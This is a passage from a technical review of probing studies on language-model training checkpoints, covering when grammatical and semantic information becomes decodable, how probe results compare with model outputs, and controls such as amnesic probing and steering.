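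Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa on WikiText-103, a much smaller corpus, and probed it after different numbers of passes. The syntactic probes came close to their best scores after 30 to 60 passes, while probes for names and semantic roles kept improving. The researchers defend comparing checkpoints this way by arguing that each gets the same kind of probe, so any difference in scores must come from the checkpoint. That is reasonable, but the difference need not be grammatical, because a probe can also do better when individual words become easier to recognise.

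*Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?* shows why each curve needs its own control. In it, Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022) ran 12 tests on checkpoints of a BERT model and a small T5 model. Two of the best scores on BERT came from the tests for the number of a sentence's subject and for whether the sentence marks grammatical person. But a probe trained on shuffled labels did just as well on the person task, so the high score there is not evidence of learning. Scores on the syntactic tasks fluctuated through much of training, and most scores on discourse (how sentences fit together) barely moved.

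### BERT's first 20,000 steps

Voloshina and colleagues found that BERT's scores on word-form tasks were stable from step 20,000. That is the earliest trained checkpoint in MultiBERTs, the public collection they used, so they could not observe most of the rise in scores, which happened before that step.

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) took the untrained versions of five MultiBERTs models, which differ in their random starting weights, and trained them again, saving 29 extra checkpoints for each, starting at step 10. With the official checkpoints, which run to step 2 million, they had 290 models to probe. They probed them on nine tasks: parts of speech, dependency relations (how each word relates to the word it depends on), semantic tags, names, coreference, topic, sentiment, question answering and inference between sentences.

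Each probe learns how much weight to give each layer, averages the layers accordingly, and applies a linear classifier to the result. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured its accuracy with F1, which penalises both missed and false labels, and also its code length, using a different code from the block-by-block one described earlier:

L = −E[Σ log₂ p(correct label | hidden state)] + KL(β ‖ γ)

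The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels. The second is the number needed to encode the probe itself, measured by how far the distribution of its weights, β, departs from a default distribution, γ, that favours weights near zero. They then divided L by its value at step 0. If a checkpoint's ratio were 40% (an invented figure), a probe on its hidden states could encode the labels in 40% of the bits needed at step 0, when the model's weights were random.

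Dividing by the step-0 value matters because the untrained models scored above 60% on parts of speech and coreference. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suspect that the probes reached these scores by memorising the random vectors of individual words.

Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. By step 10,000, parts of speech and topic had passed 90% of their final scores. Dependency relations and coreference also improved most in this period but kept improving until about step 100,000. Scores for names continued to improve after that, and those for sentiment and inference rose slightly late in training. Question answering stayed mostly near its 50% baseline. For several tasks, including parts of speech, code length kept shrinking after F1 levelled off, so the information was still becoming easier to extract.

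According to the paper's summary, a model acquires syntactic knowledge rapidly after 0.5% of training (step 10,000). This describes parts of speech much better than sentence structure. Dependency relations took about ten times as long as parts of speech to level off, and the slowest included relations between clauses, which matter most for agreement across a relative clause.

The later gains seem to have more than one source. Scores for people and organisations improved late, when scores for times and numbers had stopped improving, as one would expect if the model was still learning about particular people and companies. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the late gains in sentiment and inference come from better use of distant context. Over the same period, the probes for those tasks came to rely on higher layers. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

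The appendix reports that BERT's prediction error began to fall after about 100 steps, before any of the nine properties became much easier to decode. The probe scores began to rise only after roughly ten times as many steps. The early drop in error probably came from learning which words are common. This result counts against the idea that grammar builds up unseen before the output changes at all.

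Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured how much the tasks overlap inside the network. Each linear probe reads certain directions in the hidden state, and together these directions form a subspace. If Q_A and Q_B are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces, then

angles = arccos(singular values of Q_Aᵀ Q_B)

An angle of 0° between two subspaces means they share a direction, and 90° means they don't overlap. The subspaces for parts of speech and dependency relations were close together, and the topic subspace was further from both. The same pattern was already there at step 0, before the network had learned anything, so some of it must come from the words in the test data. The overlaps grew between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and shrank towards the end of training.

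### Speech models and a baseline trained on other sounds

de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, ran a similar study on audio in April 2026. They trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch, without transcripts, and tested every 1,000th checkpoint up to step 100,000. The models were two copies each of Wav2Vec2, HuBERT-I1 and HuBERT-I2. All of them learn by predicting masked stretches of sound, but HuBERT-I2's targets come from the hidden states of a trained HuBERT-I1.

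The nine tests ranged from basic acoustics through speech sounds, syllables, words and word meaning to parts of speech and dependency trees. Their scores use different scales, so de Heer Kloots and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each one:

f(x) = a / (1 + e^(−k(x − b))) + c

Here x is the training step, c is the level where the curve starts, a is the total rise, b is the step where the curve has risen halfway, and k sets how sudden the rise is. They rescaled the fitted curves and marked the step at which each score reached 95% of its maximum. In Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT-I1, acoustics reached this mark first, then sounds, syllables and words, and finally parts of speech and dependency trees. In HuBERT-I2, the curves were much closer together.

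The study's most useful addition is its baseline, a Wav2Vec2 model trained for 100,000 steps on 900 hours of non-speech sounds. Training on any kind of sound can teach a network to represent loudness, pitch and timing, which may carry clues about language that an untrained baseline misses. For example, a word's duration could help predict its part of speech. The baseline model can pick up such clues without learning any language, so only the part of a speech model's score above the baseline is evidence of learning from speech.

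In the Wav2Vec2 model that de Heer Kloots and colleagues show in detail, most scores passed the baseline at around step 10,000. Scores for parts of speech passed it only at about step 25,000, and those for dependency trees at about step 50,000. Most curves rose from the start, so someone who looked only at when they began to rise would conclude that syntax became decodable far earlier than it did.

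As a further control in the dependency test, De Heer Kloots and colleagues compared the recovered trees with the true ones and with a simple chain linking each word to its neighbours. The speech models' trees eventually became closer to the true trees than to the chain, while the baseline model's trees were closer to the chain.

None of the text studies has an equivalent baseline. *Probing Across Time* comes closest. It also ran its probes on GloVe word vectors, which are learned from real text but are the same for a given word in every sentence. A stricter baseline would be a model trained for the same number of steps on text with scrambled word order. It would learn which words are common and which occur together, but no sentence structure.

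### Does syntax come before meaning?

The studies agree that parts of speech become decodable early in text models, but not on whether syntax comes before meaning.

| Study | Model | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saphra and Lopez | LSTM | Parts of speech early | Topic last to settle |
| Chiang and colleagues | ALBERT | Most gains by step 100,000 | Rises at the same time; semantic roles peak near step 150,000 |
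| Nikoulina and colleagues | RoBERTa | Near its best after 30–60 passes | Names and semantic roles keep improving |
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | BERT | Parts of speech by step 10,000; dependency relations by about 100,000 | Topic by step 10,000; coreference by about 100,000; names later |
| de Heer Kloots and colleagues | Wav2Vec2, HuBERT-I1 | Last | Word meaning before syntax |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. "Meaning" includes the topic of a text, which a few words can reveal, and semantic roles, which depend on sentence structure. "Syntax" includes parts of speech, which can often be identified from the word alone, and relations between clauses. In BERT, easy tasks of both kinds came early and harder ones came later, so difficulty explains the order better than a division between syntax and meaning.

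Speech models also have to find the words in a continuous stream of sound, whereas text models receive input already split into tokens. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest this could be why syntax emerges last in speech models, though they say testing this would require a causal experiment.

The order in which properties seem to be learned can also depend on how a study defines "learned". Suppose a property counts as learned once its probe reaches 90% of its final score. In an invented example, a part-of-speech probe rises from 60% to 90%, and a dependency probe rises from 10% to 80%. The part-of-speech probe reaches the threshold at 81%, after 70% of its total improvement, while the dependency probe reaches it at 72%, after 89% of its total improvement. Parts of speech would therefore seem to be learned faster even if both probes improved at the same relative rate. Measuring progress as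 a share of each probe's total improvement since step 0 avoids this.

### Steps, tokens and percentages

How early "early" is depends heavily on the unit. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' milestone for parts of speech is step 10,000 of 2 million, or 0.5% of the run. Each step covers 256 pairs of sentences, and a pair averages about 52 tokens, so

10,000 × 256 × 52 ≈ 133 million tokens

BERT learns by predicting only the masked tokens, about 14% of the total, so by then it had trained on only about 19 million predictions. A model like Pythia predicts every token in its input.

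The table shows where the milestone would fall in two other training runs if it stayed constant in each unit.

| Unit held constant | RoBERTa in *Probing Across Time* | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | step 10,000 | step 10,000 |
| 0.5% of the run | step 5,000 | step 715 |
| 133 million tokens | about step 1,040 | about step 63 |

For Pythia, the three answers range from step 63 to step 10,000. The lowest is implausible because Pythia is still learning word pairs then, and the middle one falls in a gap between its public checkpoints. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues looked at some larger text-generating models, but scores had already levelled off at the earliest checkpoints available to them. Pythia's early checkpoints now make it possible to look for the earlier rise in scores.

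Percentages of training are the least reliable unit because they depend on when the developers chose to stop. The MultiBERTs models trained for twice as many steps as the original BERT, so the same 10,000 steps are 0.5% of a MultiBERTs run but would be 1% of the original run. De Heer Kloots and colleagues extended some of their models to 200,000 steps, which moves the point where dependency trees passed the baseline from 50% of training to 25%.

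A small percentage of training can also be a lot of text. For Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa, 20% of training is 200,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens. That is nearly 200 times the 133 million tokens in the BERT result, although both papers describe linguistic learning as fast. Their thresholds and tasks differ, so the two figures don't show that RoBERTa learned more slowly. Readers can make these conversions themselves if a study reports the step, the tokens per step and the length of the run.

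### Refitted and frozen probes

All these studies fit a new probe at every checkpoint, or a new alignment for SVCCA. A refitted probe measures whether the property is recoverable at that step in any form the probe can use. The alternative is to train one probe, usually on the final checkpoint, and apply it frozen to all the others, which measures whether the property is already stored in the form it has at the end of training.

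A simple model shows how far the two curves can diverge. Suppose the hidden states of plural and singular subjects lie at a distance d on either side of a midpoint along one direction, with random noise of size σ in every direction. If training later turns that direction by an angle φ, then

refitted accuracy = Φ(d / σ)

frozen accuracy = Φ(d cos φ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d/σ = 2, the refitted probe scores 97.7% at every checkpoint. The frozen probe scores 92% on a checkpoint whose direction is 45° from the final one, 84% at 60°, 64% at 80° and 50% at 90°. A researcher who saw only the frozen curve might conclude that the model learned number gradually, when in this example the information was there all along.

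The angles reported in *Subspace Chronicles* suggest that, in practice, a probe trained on the final checkpoint could fail on an early one that contains the same information. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the subspace for a task moved by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, the shifts had fallen to between 5° and 20°. Between models with different random starting weights, the angles were above 80°, so a probe trained on one model would probably be useless on another. Some of this movement may come from how the probes were fitted, since two different probes can sometimes read the same information equally well.

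A major advantage of frozen probes is that they can't memorise words from the early checkpoint, because they aren't trained on its hidden states. If a probe trained on the final checkpoint can tell singular from plural subjects at step 1,000, on nouns absent from the probe's training data, that is stronger evidence than the same score from a refitted probe. The experimenter should still run the probe at step 0, and should first subtract each checkpoint's average hidden state, because a general shift in the hidden states could otherwise push every example to one side of the probe's threshold.

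Between steps 100 and 1,000 of BERT's training, the probes relied most on layers in the lower half of the network, then shifted to higher layers until about step 10,000. A refitted probe that always reads the same layer could therefore show a rise or fall when the information has only moved to another layer, so the experimenter should test every layer at every checkpoint.

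## Information that is decodable before the output expresses it

To test whether a checkpoint's output already reflects the information a probe recovers, an experimenter can apply both the probe and the model's own next-word readout to the same hidden state.

### How a state can hold an answer the readout doesn't express

Suppose a checkpoint's last hidden state, y, has only two coordinates. It is always (1, 0.5) after a plural subject and (−1, 0.5) after a singular one, so only the first coordinate depends on the subject. Let d = w_are − w_is be the answer-difference vector. If the margin, d · y, is positive, "are" gets the higher logit, and if it is negative, "is" does.

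| Answer-difference vector | Margin, plural subject | Margin, singular subject | Readout accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| (0.3, 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 100% |
| (0.6, 1) | 1.1 | −0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 100% | 100% |

With the vector (0, 1), the first coordinate has no effect on the readout's comparison of the two verbs, so the model ranks "are" higher every time. A probe scores 100% throughout because it learns its own direction from labelled examples, and the first coordinate always separates the two cases.

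The vector (0.3, 1) also gives 50% accuracy, but the margin is 0.6 higher after a plural subject than after a singular one. The difference score D, introduced earlier for sentence pairs, would detect this, while accuracy stays at 50% until the singular margin falls below zero.

Training can also make the output express the answer by changing the hidden states while the readout stays fixed. If d stays at (0, 1) and the hidden states move to (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), the margins become 1 and −1, and accuracy also rises from 50% to 100%. The output alone doesn't show whether the states or the readout changed.

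He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, published in October 2026, try to separate these two causes. If y and w are a hidden state and a token's readout row at an earlier checkpoint, and Δ marks the change by a later one, the token's logit changes by

Δz = Δy · w + y · Δw + Δy · Δw

The term Δy · w is the effect of changing the state while keeping the old readout, y · Δw is the effect of changing the readout while keeping the old state, and Δy · Δw appears only when both change. The same split works for margins, with d in place of w.

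The joint term can be the largest. Suppose the state after a plural subject changes from (0.2, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) while the readout d changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The margin rises from 0.5 to 1. Changing only the state would have had no effect, and changing only the readout would have lowered the margin by 0.3, so the joint term is 0.8.

### Agreement in Pythia at step 512

He and colleagues' simplest test uses 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", made from 20 nouns and eight phrases, and compares the scores of "are" and "is". At each of 32 Pythia checkpoints, they save the hidden state at the last token, just before the readout, and measure it in three ways:

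- The model's own readout scores both verbs, and the experimenters count how often the correct one wins.
- A linear probe predicts whether the subject is singular or plural, with separate nouns for training and testing.
- In a readout swap, the readout of a different checkpoint scores the same hidden state.

They also sweep over the readouts of all the other intermediate checkpoints and report the best result. They test the final readout separately.

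In Pythia-6.9B, the probe is close to 100% accurate by step 512, while the model's own readout and the best readout in the sweep are still at chance. He and colleagues also ran a larger set of tests with a slightly different linear probe, choosing the best readout on half the prompts and scoring it on the other half. The table gives percentages.

| Model and test | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best swept readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
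|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple prompts | 60 | 93 | 50 | 49 | 100 |
| 6.9B, varied phrases | 43 | 95 | 49 | 48 | 90 |
| 1B, simple prompts | 45 | 97 | 50 | 49 | 100 |
| 1B, varied phrases | 53 | 98 | 48 | 48 | 93 |
| 1B, subject relative clauses | 56 | 100 | 22 | 39 | 55 |
| 6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 60 | 63 | 48 | 48 | 90 |

This is the most direct evidence that an early checkpoint can contain grammatical information its scores don't show. The untrained probes are mostly near chance, so training must have made the information easier to recover. For "himself" and "herself", however, the probe and the model's own readout improve together, and by step 2,000 the readout is slightly ahead (90% against 85%).

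The 22% score on relative clauses is also odd. Half the subjects are singular, so a model that always preferred the same verb form would score 50%. The model must have followed some cue in the prompts that usually led to the wrong verb.

The probe results show that the number of the first noun is decodable at the verb's position. Because the subject is the first noun in all these agreement prompts, a model could carry that number forward without having worked out which noun is the subject. Prompts like "The bankers knew the officer", where the first noun is not the subject of the upcoming verb, would help to separate the two possibilities. A probe that only counted plural nouns would also get every simple prompt right, since the second noun in those is always singular. On the prompts with varied phrases, where the two nouns differ in number in 966 of the 2,000, it would score about 76%, well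 below the actual 95% and 98%.

The length of the gap is also unclear. The model's own readout has improved by the next public checkpoint, step 1,000, about a billion tokens later, but it could have begun to express the answer at any point in between.

Another test uses prompts like "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", where the answer is "Jane". At step 0, before Pythia-6.9B has been trained at all, a probe on the model predicts whether the answer is the first or second name with 92.8% accuracy. Most of the early gap between probe accuracy and output accuracy on this test therefore can't be evidence of learning.

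### What the failed sweep implies

By step 2,000, Pythia-6.9B chooses the right verb on every simple prompt, but neither that checkpoint's readout nor any other in the sweep does better than chance on the step-512 hidden states. If the step-512 model had lacked only a good readout, a later one should have fixed its answers, so the hidden states also had to change. This counts against the simplest account, in which the model learns agreement first and its readout improves later.

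The sweep could have failed in two ways. The later readouts may separate "are" from "is" along a direction that carries no information about the subject at step 512. This is plausible, since the directions that carried grammatical information in BERT also changed a lot early in training. Alternatively, the later readouts may pick up some of the information but be so biased toward one verb that it scores higher for every subject, as with the vector (0.3, 1). Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but subtracting each readout's average margin over singular and plural subjects would.

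In both cases, the probe's direction is a readout that suits the step-512 states, but the readouts that training produced don't suit them. The probe result is therefore evidence of usable information, but not of a finished ability that only needs the right output layer.

Replacing the checkpoint's readout with the final one gives a more encouraging but fragile result. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B scores 80.0% on the simple prompts with its own readout and 92.5% with the final readout applied to the same hidden states. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the preferred verb changes from "is" to "are".

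But the coordinates of a network can drift during training, so He and colleagues repeated the swap after an orthogonal Procrustes alignment. This finds the rotation R (reflections are also allowed) that makes the final readout as similar as possible to the early one:

minimise ‖W_final R − W_early‖

Accuracy fell to 56.6%. A rotation preserves the lengths of the readout's rows and the angles between them, so the gain can't come from a better arrangement of the rows relative to each other. It depends on how the final readout happens to be oriented relative to the early states. The alignment could also have caused the drop, since it fits a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and may distort the one direction that separates "are" from "is". Still, the 92.5% is weak evidence that a poor readout was all that held the step-1,000 model back.

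### Does the readout lag in general?

The evidence that the readout lags behind the model's internal states is stronger for predicting text than for agreement. He et al. tested Pythia-1B on 173,229 next-token predictions from Wikipedia articles in nine languages. Applying the step-1,000 readout to step-256 states, in place of the step-256 readout, reduced average loss by 1.50 nats, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 4.5. For step-512 states, the reduction was 0.15 nats.

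Most of this gain comes from languages other than English. Pythia trained mostly on English, but English supplies only 2.3% of the predictions. For English text, the best available swap gained only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512. The step-1,000 readout, which gave the large average gain at step 256, made English predictions 0.73 nats worse. The early readout was therefore already close to the best one available for English, the language of the agreement tests.

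The timing of changes in the readout fits a lag somewhat better. He and colleagues tracked these changes with a method they developed, parameter-trajectory crosscoding, which describes every token's readout row at all 32 checkpoints as a combination of a few directions from one shared dictionary. In all three Pythia sizes they tested, the readout changed most between step 512 and about step 1,600. Categories of word meaning, such as nouns for animals, also became decodable from Pythia-160M's readout rows around this time, and all 35 categories tested were decodable by step 1,000. Agreement accuracy rose during the same period, but that doesn't show that one change caused the other. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest changes also came early, but they weren't clearly distinguishable from chance.

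He and colleagues also used the dictionary to show that agreement depends on only a small part of the hidden state. They found the eight directions in the final readout that contributed most to the choice between "are" and "is", removed them from Pythia-1B's step-1,000 hidden states, and scored the result with the model's own readout. The edit removed at most 1% of each state's length, yet accuracy fell from 78.1% to 50.0%. The early readout was therefore already using these directions to choose the verb. A general measure like next-token loss could easily miss a change in such a small part of the state.

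### Changing how fast the readout learns

He and colleagues also tested the readout's influence by training four small models, each with 31 million parameters. All four started from the same random weights and trained on the same 10 billion tokens from Pythia's training data in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate or four times the normal rate. The fourth kept the normal rate but had a shorter warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises.

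Speeding up the readout made it develop earlier and narrowed the gap between probe and output. The gap had closed by step 1,024 at the normal and fast rates, and by step 2,048 at the slow rate. In the slow model, the step-512 readout improved predictions from step-256 states by 0.91 nats, and this gain remained after the rotation that undid the agreement result in Pythia-1B. In the fast model, no other checkpoint's readout improved on the current one.

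These runs are good evidence that a slow readout can delay expression, because the experimenters changed only the readout's learning rate in the training recipe. However, they probed for the next token's frequency class, which was one of four groups from common to rare. Models learn about token frequency before almost anything else, so a slow readout may not affect the expression of agreement in the same way. Each setting also had only one run. The readout held about 42% of the parameters in these models, but holds about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate could matter less in larger models. And because the readout determines the training signal that reaches the layers below it, changing its learning rate also changed the hidden states.

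The learning rate strongly affected early results but barely changed the final ones. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fast model's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal model's and 2.08 nats below the slow model's. By the end of training, all four models were within 0.06 nats of each other. Comparing two early checkpoints by their output could therefore lead someone to mistake a faster readout for a better model.

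### Arithmetic, and gaps created by the metric

Billa (2026) reports in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* that information could be decoded before the output expressed it on a different kind of task. Billa trained Transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting lists, comparing numbers, finding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, addition, multiplication, and remainders. A model counted as having acquired a task once it got at least 50% of answers completely right at three checkpoints in a row.

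Billa then trained linear probes to predict the correct next character of each answer from the last layer's hidden states, at every size except the largest. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, the probes beat the model on all eight tasks. The smallest model gives typical results at medium difficulty:

| Task | Model: whole answers correct | Probe: characters correct |
|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 0% | 81% |
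| Odd or even | 49% | 87% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% |
| Multiplying a one-digit by a two-digit number | 44% | 76% |

The two columns measure different things, as Billa acknowledges, and this could explain much of the gap. A system that gets each digit right 75% of the time, independently, would get 0.75² ≈ 56% of two-digit answers and 0.75³ ≈ 42% of three-digit answers completely right. Sums of two-digit numbers have two or three digits, and the model scored 43% on them. So for addition, the model may have been producing individual digits about as accurately as the probe predicted them.

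The odd-or-even result is even less impressive. The models spell out "ODD" or "EVEN" one letter at a time, and the first letter determines the rest. A probe that guessed the first letter and got the rest right would score 6 out of 7, or about 86%, without knowing anything about the bits. Copying is harder to explain this way, because 81% accuracy per character would give about 35% accuracy on five-character answers (0.81⁵), and the model got no answers right. But the model passed 50% at the next checkpoint, only 100 steps later. A fairer comparison would score the model's own top choice for each character.

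Billa also measured the log-probability the models gave to the correct answers. The log-probability passed the midpoint between its starting and final values 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. Billa connects this with a 2023 argument by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo that an ability can seem to emerge suddenly because of the metric, when accuracy jumps but log-probability improves gradually.

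The log-probability of the correct answer can rise halfway to its final value while accuracy is still low. The models' vocabulary has 41 characters, so a model that starts by guessing gives each correct character a log-probability of about ln(1/41) = −3.7. If it ends near 0, the midpoint is about −1.86, or a probability of 0.16 per character. A model sampling with those probabilities would get a three-digit answer right about 0.4% of the time. Measured accuracy at the midpoint was usually between 0% and 15%.

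Billa concludes that passing the midpoint doesn't count as acquiring the task, which is reasonable, since the model still gets nearly every answer wrong. But the early rise in log-probability means that the model's scores had begun to shift toward the correct characters, so information that seems hidden when researchers count only perfect answers may already be partly expressed in the scores.

The metric can't explain the agreement gap in Pythia in the same way, because "are" and "is" are single tokens, so the model doesn't have to get several tokens right in a row. Accuracy still has a threshold. In the two-dimensional example, it jumps from 50% to 100% between the vectors (0.3, 1) and (0.6, 1), while the difference between the plural and singular margins grows steadily. Reporting that difference would remove the artificial jump but wouldn't reveal the cause. He and colleagues point out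 that a smoothly rising margin can come from either the hidden states or the readout.

Billa also reports that RankMe, which measures how many directions the hidden states use, falls sharply and recovers before the models learn any of the hard tasks. But this collapse happened within roughly the first 1,000 steps on every task and at every model size. An event that always comes early will precede anything the model learns late, so the order alone is weak evidence about whether a particular ability will emerge.

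### Gaps that remain after training

For some constructions, the gap between probe and output persists to the end of training, so it doesn't always mean that a model is partway through learning something. In the final Pythia-6.9B, the probe scores 100% on both kinds of relative clause, but the model chooses the right verb only 75% of the time after a subject relative clause ("The author that admires the senators…") and 91% after an object relative clause. The best swapped readouts raise these figures by only 4 and 2 points. The probe already scored 73% on both before the model was trained, so training doesn't account for all of the final probe's accuracy. In Pythia-1B, however, the probe on subject relative clauses started near chance, at 56%, and the final model still got only 79% right.

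Other information, such as the grammatical number of a nearer noun, may outweigh the subject's number when the model scores the verbs, as Lakretz and colleagues suspected of their LSTM. So even if information is decodable at an early checkpoint, the model may not later express it reliably.

The gap is larger for number comparison, but it is much weaker evidence of competence. When prompted for the smaller of two numbers, the final Pythia-6.9B ranks the correct one higher 45% of the time, while a probe on the same states scores 100%. A probe at step 0, before any training, already scores 86%, probably because it can learn a value for each number from its token. The final gap therefore doesn't show that the model has compared the numbers.

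A probe can also beat a finished model's probabilities at judging grammar in general. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, from May 2026, made faulty copies of 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden states of six models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, to tell the originals from the copies. They compared the probes with the models' average log-probability per token on tests that were not used to train the probes. The table shows the percentage of sentence pairs each method got right with one of the models, Gemma-2-9B.

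| Test | Log-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP overall | 75 | 88 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 83 | 95 |
| Quantifiers | 62 | 84 |
| Anaphor agreement ("themselves" or "itself") | 99 | 98 |
| Ellipsis | 82 | 74 |
| Dutch sentence pairs | 86 | 84 |

The probe's advantage varies a lot between models, and for OLMo-3-7B the probe and probability were almost tied on BLiMP overall. Probability did better than the probe on anaphor agreement and ellipsis in all six models, and on the Dutch pairs in all four models tested on them. It was also better at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical, as with "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle".

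The probe was especially useful for sentences that don't come in matched pairs. The study measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where guessing gives 50%. On BLiMP, Gemma-2-9B's probe reached 79% and its log-probability only 58%. Log-probability does badly here because it also depends on word choice, and there is no matched sentence to cancel out that effect.

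This gap isn't quite a failure to express an answer, because next-word training doesn't require the model to produce a single score for grammaticality. When a model chooses between "are" and "is", its readout compares those two tokens directly. The probe, however, is trained on examples labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The results suggest that finished models encode something about grammar that is partly separate from probability. The study didn't test earlier checkpoints, so its results don't show when that information appears.

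*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026) follows the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model answers through training. It gives OLMo 3 models nine numbered sentences and adds a vector to the hidden states of every word in one of them. The model then has to say which sentence was altered by answering with a digit from 1 to 9, so guessing gives 11.1% accuracy. A linear probe predicts the altered sentence from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

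| OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The early gap is large, but part of the probe's success doesn't depend on training. At step 0, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for one trained on shuffled labels. The added vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state, and random weights pass some trace of it to later positions. When the vector was only as long as a typical hidden state, the best probe's score rose from 18.3% at step 0 to 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens, so training made the location easier to recover.

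The model's 11.1% is hard to interpret because the question is difficult for reasons unrelated to the added vector. A checkpoint has to follow an instruction and match a sentence to its number, and after 8.4 billion tokens of training it may not be able to answer any question in that format. A question about the text itself, such as which sentence mentions a train, would help show whether it can. Agreement prompts avoid this problem because they only require the model to predict the next word.

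The size of the gap in the finished model also depends on the layer where the vector is added. The researchers chose layer 0, the first layer, after seeing that it gave the released model its best answers. When they added the vector at layer 6, the probe scored 83.1% and the model only 37.7%, which widened the gap from about 10 points to 45. The choice of layer alone can therefore make the same model seem to express either nearly everything a probe can decode or less than half of it.

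## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the output. In the two-coordinate example, a probe could read the subject's number perfectly from the first coordinate. But with the answer-difference vector (0, 1), erasing that coordinate would not change any of the model's verb choices.

Real networks have plenty of room for information they don't use. For example, attention may bring a noun's vector to the verb's position because the noun's meaning helps predict the next word, but the vector also contains the noun's number. To find out whether the model uses number to choose the verb, an experimenter has to change that information inside the network and see whether the verb scores change.

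### Removing a direction

The standard way to remove information is amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. The experimenter trains a linear probe for number at one layer, scales its weight vector w to length 1, and subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

h_new = h − (w · h) w

The remaining layers then run on h_new. If agreement accuracy falls, something in that direction mattered to the later layers.

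Removing one direction is rarely enough. Suppose the hidden state is (s + n, n), where s is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and n is noise that averages zero. A probe can recover s exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Suppose also that the model's margin for "are" over "is" is the sum of the two coordinates, s + 2n. Removing the probe's direction leaves that sum unchanged, so the model's choices stay the same even though its margin depends on number. A new probe trained on the edited states would find the direction (1, 1), which still carries some information about s. Amnesic probing therefore keeps training new probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats chance.

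Removing the directions a probe finds also removes other information, so the experimenter needs a control that damages the states equally. Removing the same number of random directions usually does too little damage. In a state of 2,048 numbers, a random direction holds on average 1/2,048 of the squared length, and the probe's direction may hold much more. A fairer control adds to each state a random vector with the same length as the part the real edit removed.

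Even with good controls, removal may have no effect because later attention heads still get the subject's number from its own position, which the edit didn't touch. Or it may have an effect only because the network works poorly when its internal states are altered. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compares some internal structures to the human tailbone. A structure may no longer be useful but be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage.

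### Adding a direction

Steering adds a vector instead of removing one:

h_new = h + αu

Here u is a vector of length 1 that points from singular to plural, and α sets the strength of the edit. After "The farmer near the parent", the edit should raise the score of "are" relative to "is". The experimenter should report results for singular and plural prompts separately, because a push toward the plural helps the correct answer after plural subjects and hurts it after singular ones. The average effect on correct answers can therefore be zero even when the steering works.

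Any large enough push will change the output somehow. The usual control is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layer, which gives

z = (effect of u − average random effect) / standard deviation of random effects

When the edit comes just before the readout, the size of z has a simple meaning. The margin changes by α(u · d), where d is the answer-difference vector. For random directions in n dimensions, that change averages zero and has a standard deviation of α‖d‖/√n, so

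z ≈ √n cos θ

where θ is the angle between u and d. With 2,048 dimensions, a direction 87° from d already gives a z of about 2.4. The strength α cancels because the random vectors are equally long. In earlier layers the relationship is less simple, because the layers that follow aren't linear.

Even if adding a probe's direction has no effect on the output, that still doesn't show that the model ignores the property. In the noisy example, adding (1, −1) leaves the margin unchanged, while adding (1, 0), which points from the average singular state to the average plural state, raises it. The probe learned (1, −1) because that direction cancels the noise, so it works well for reading number even though adding it doesn't change the verb.

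### Wrong answers whose scores contain the label

A probe that succeeds exactly where the model fails can mislead, even though it seems to be the strongest sign of hidden competence. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, September 2026) explains why, using a binding task. Each prompt lists several names, each paired with a one-word task, and after some distracting words asks for the task of one of the names. The pairings are new in every prompt, so the model has to use distant context. With six pairs and 25 possible tasks, a random guess is right 4% of the time, and a guess among the six listed tasks is right 16.7% of the time.

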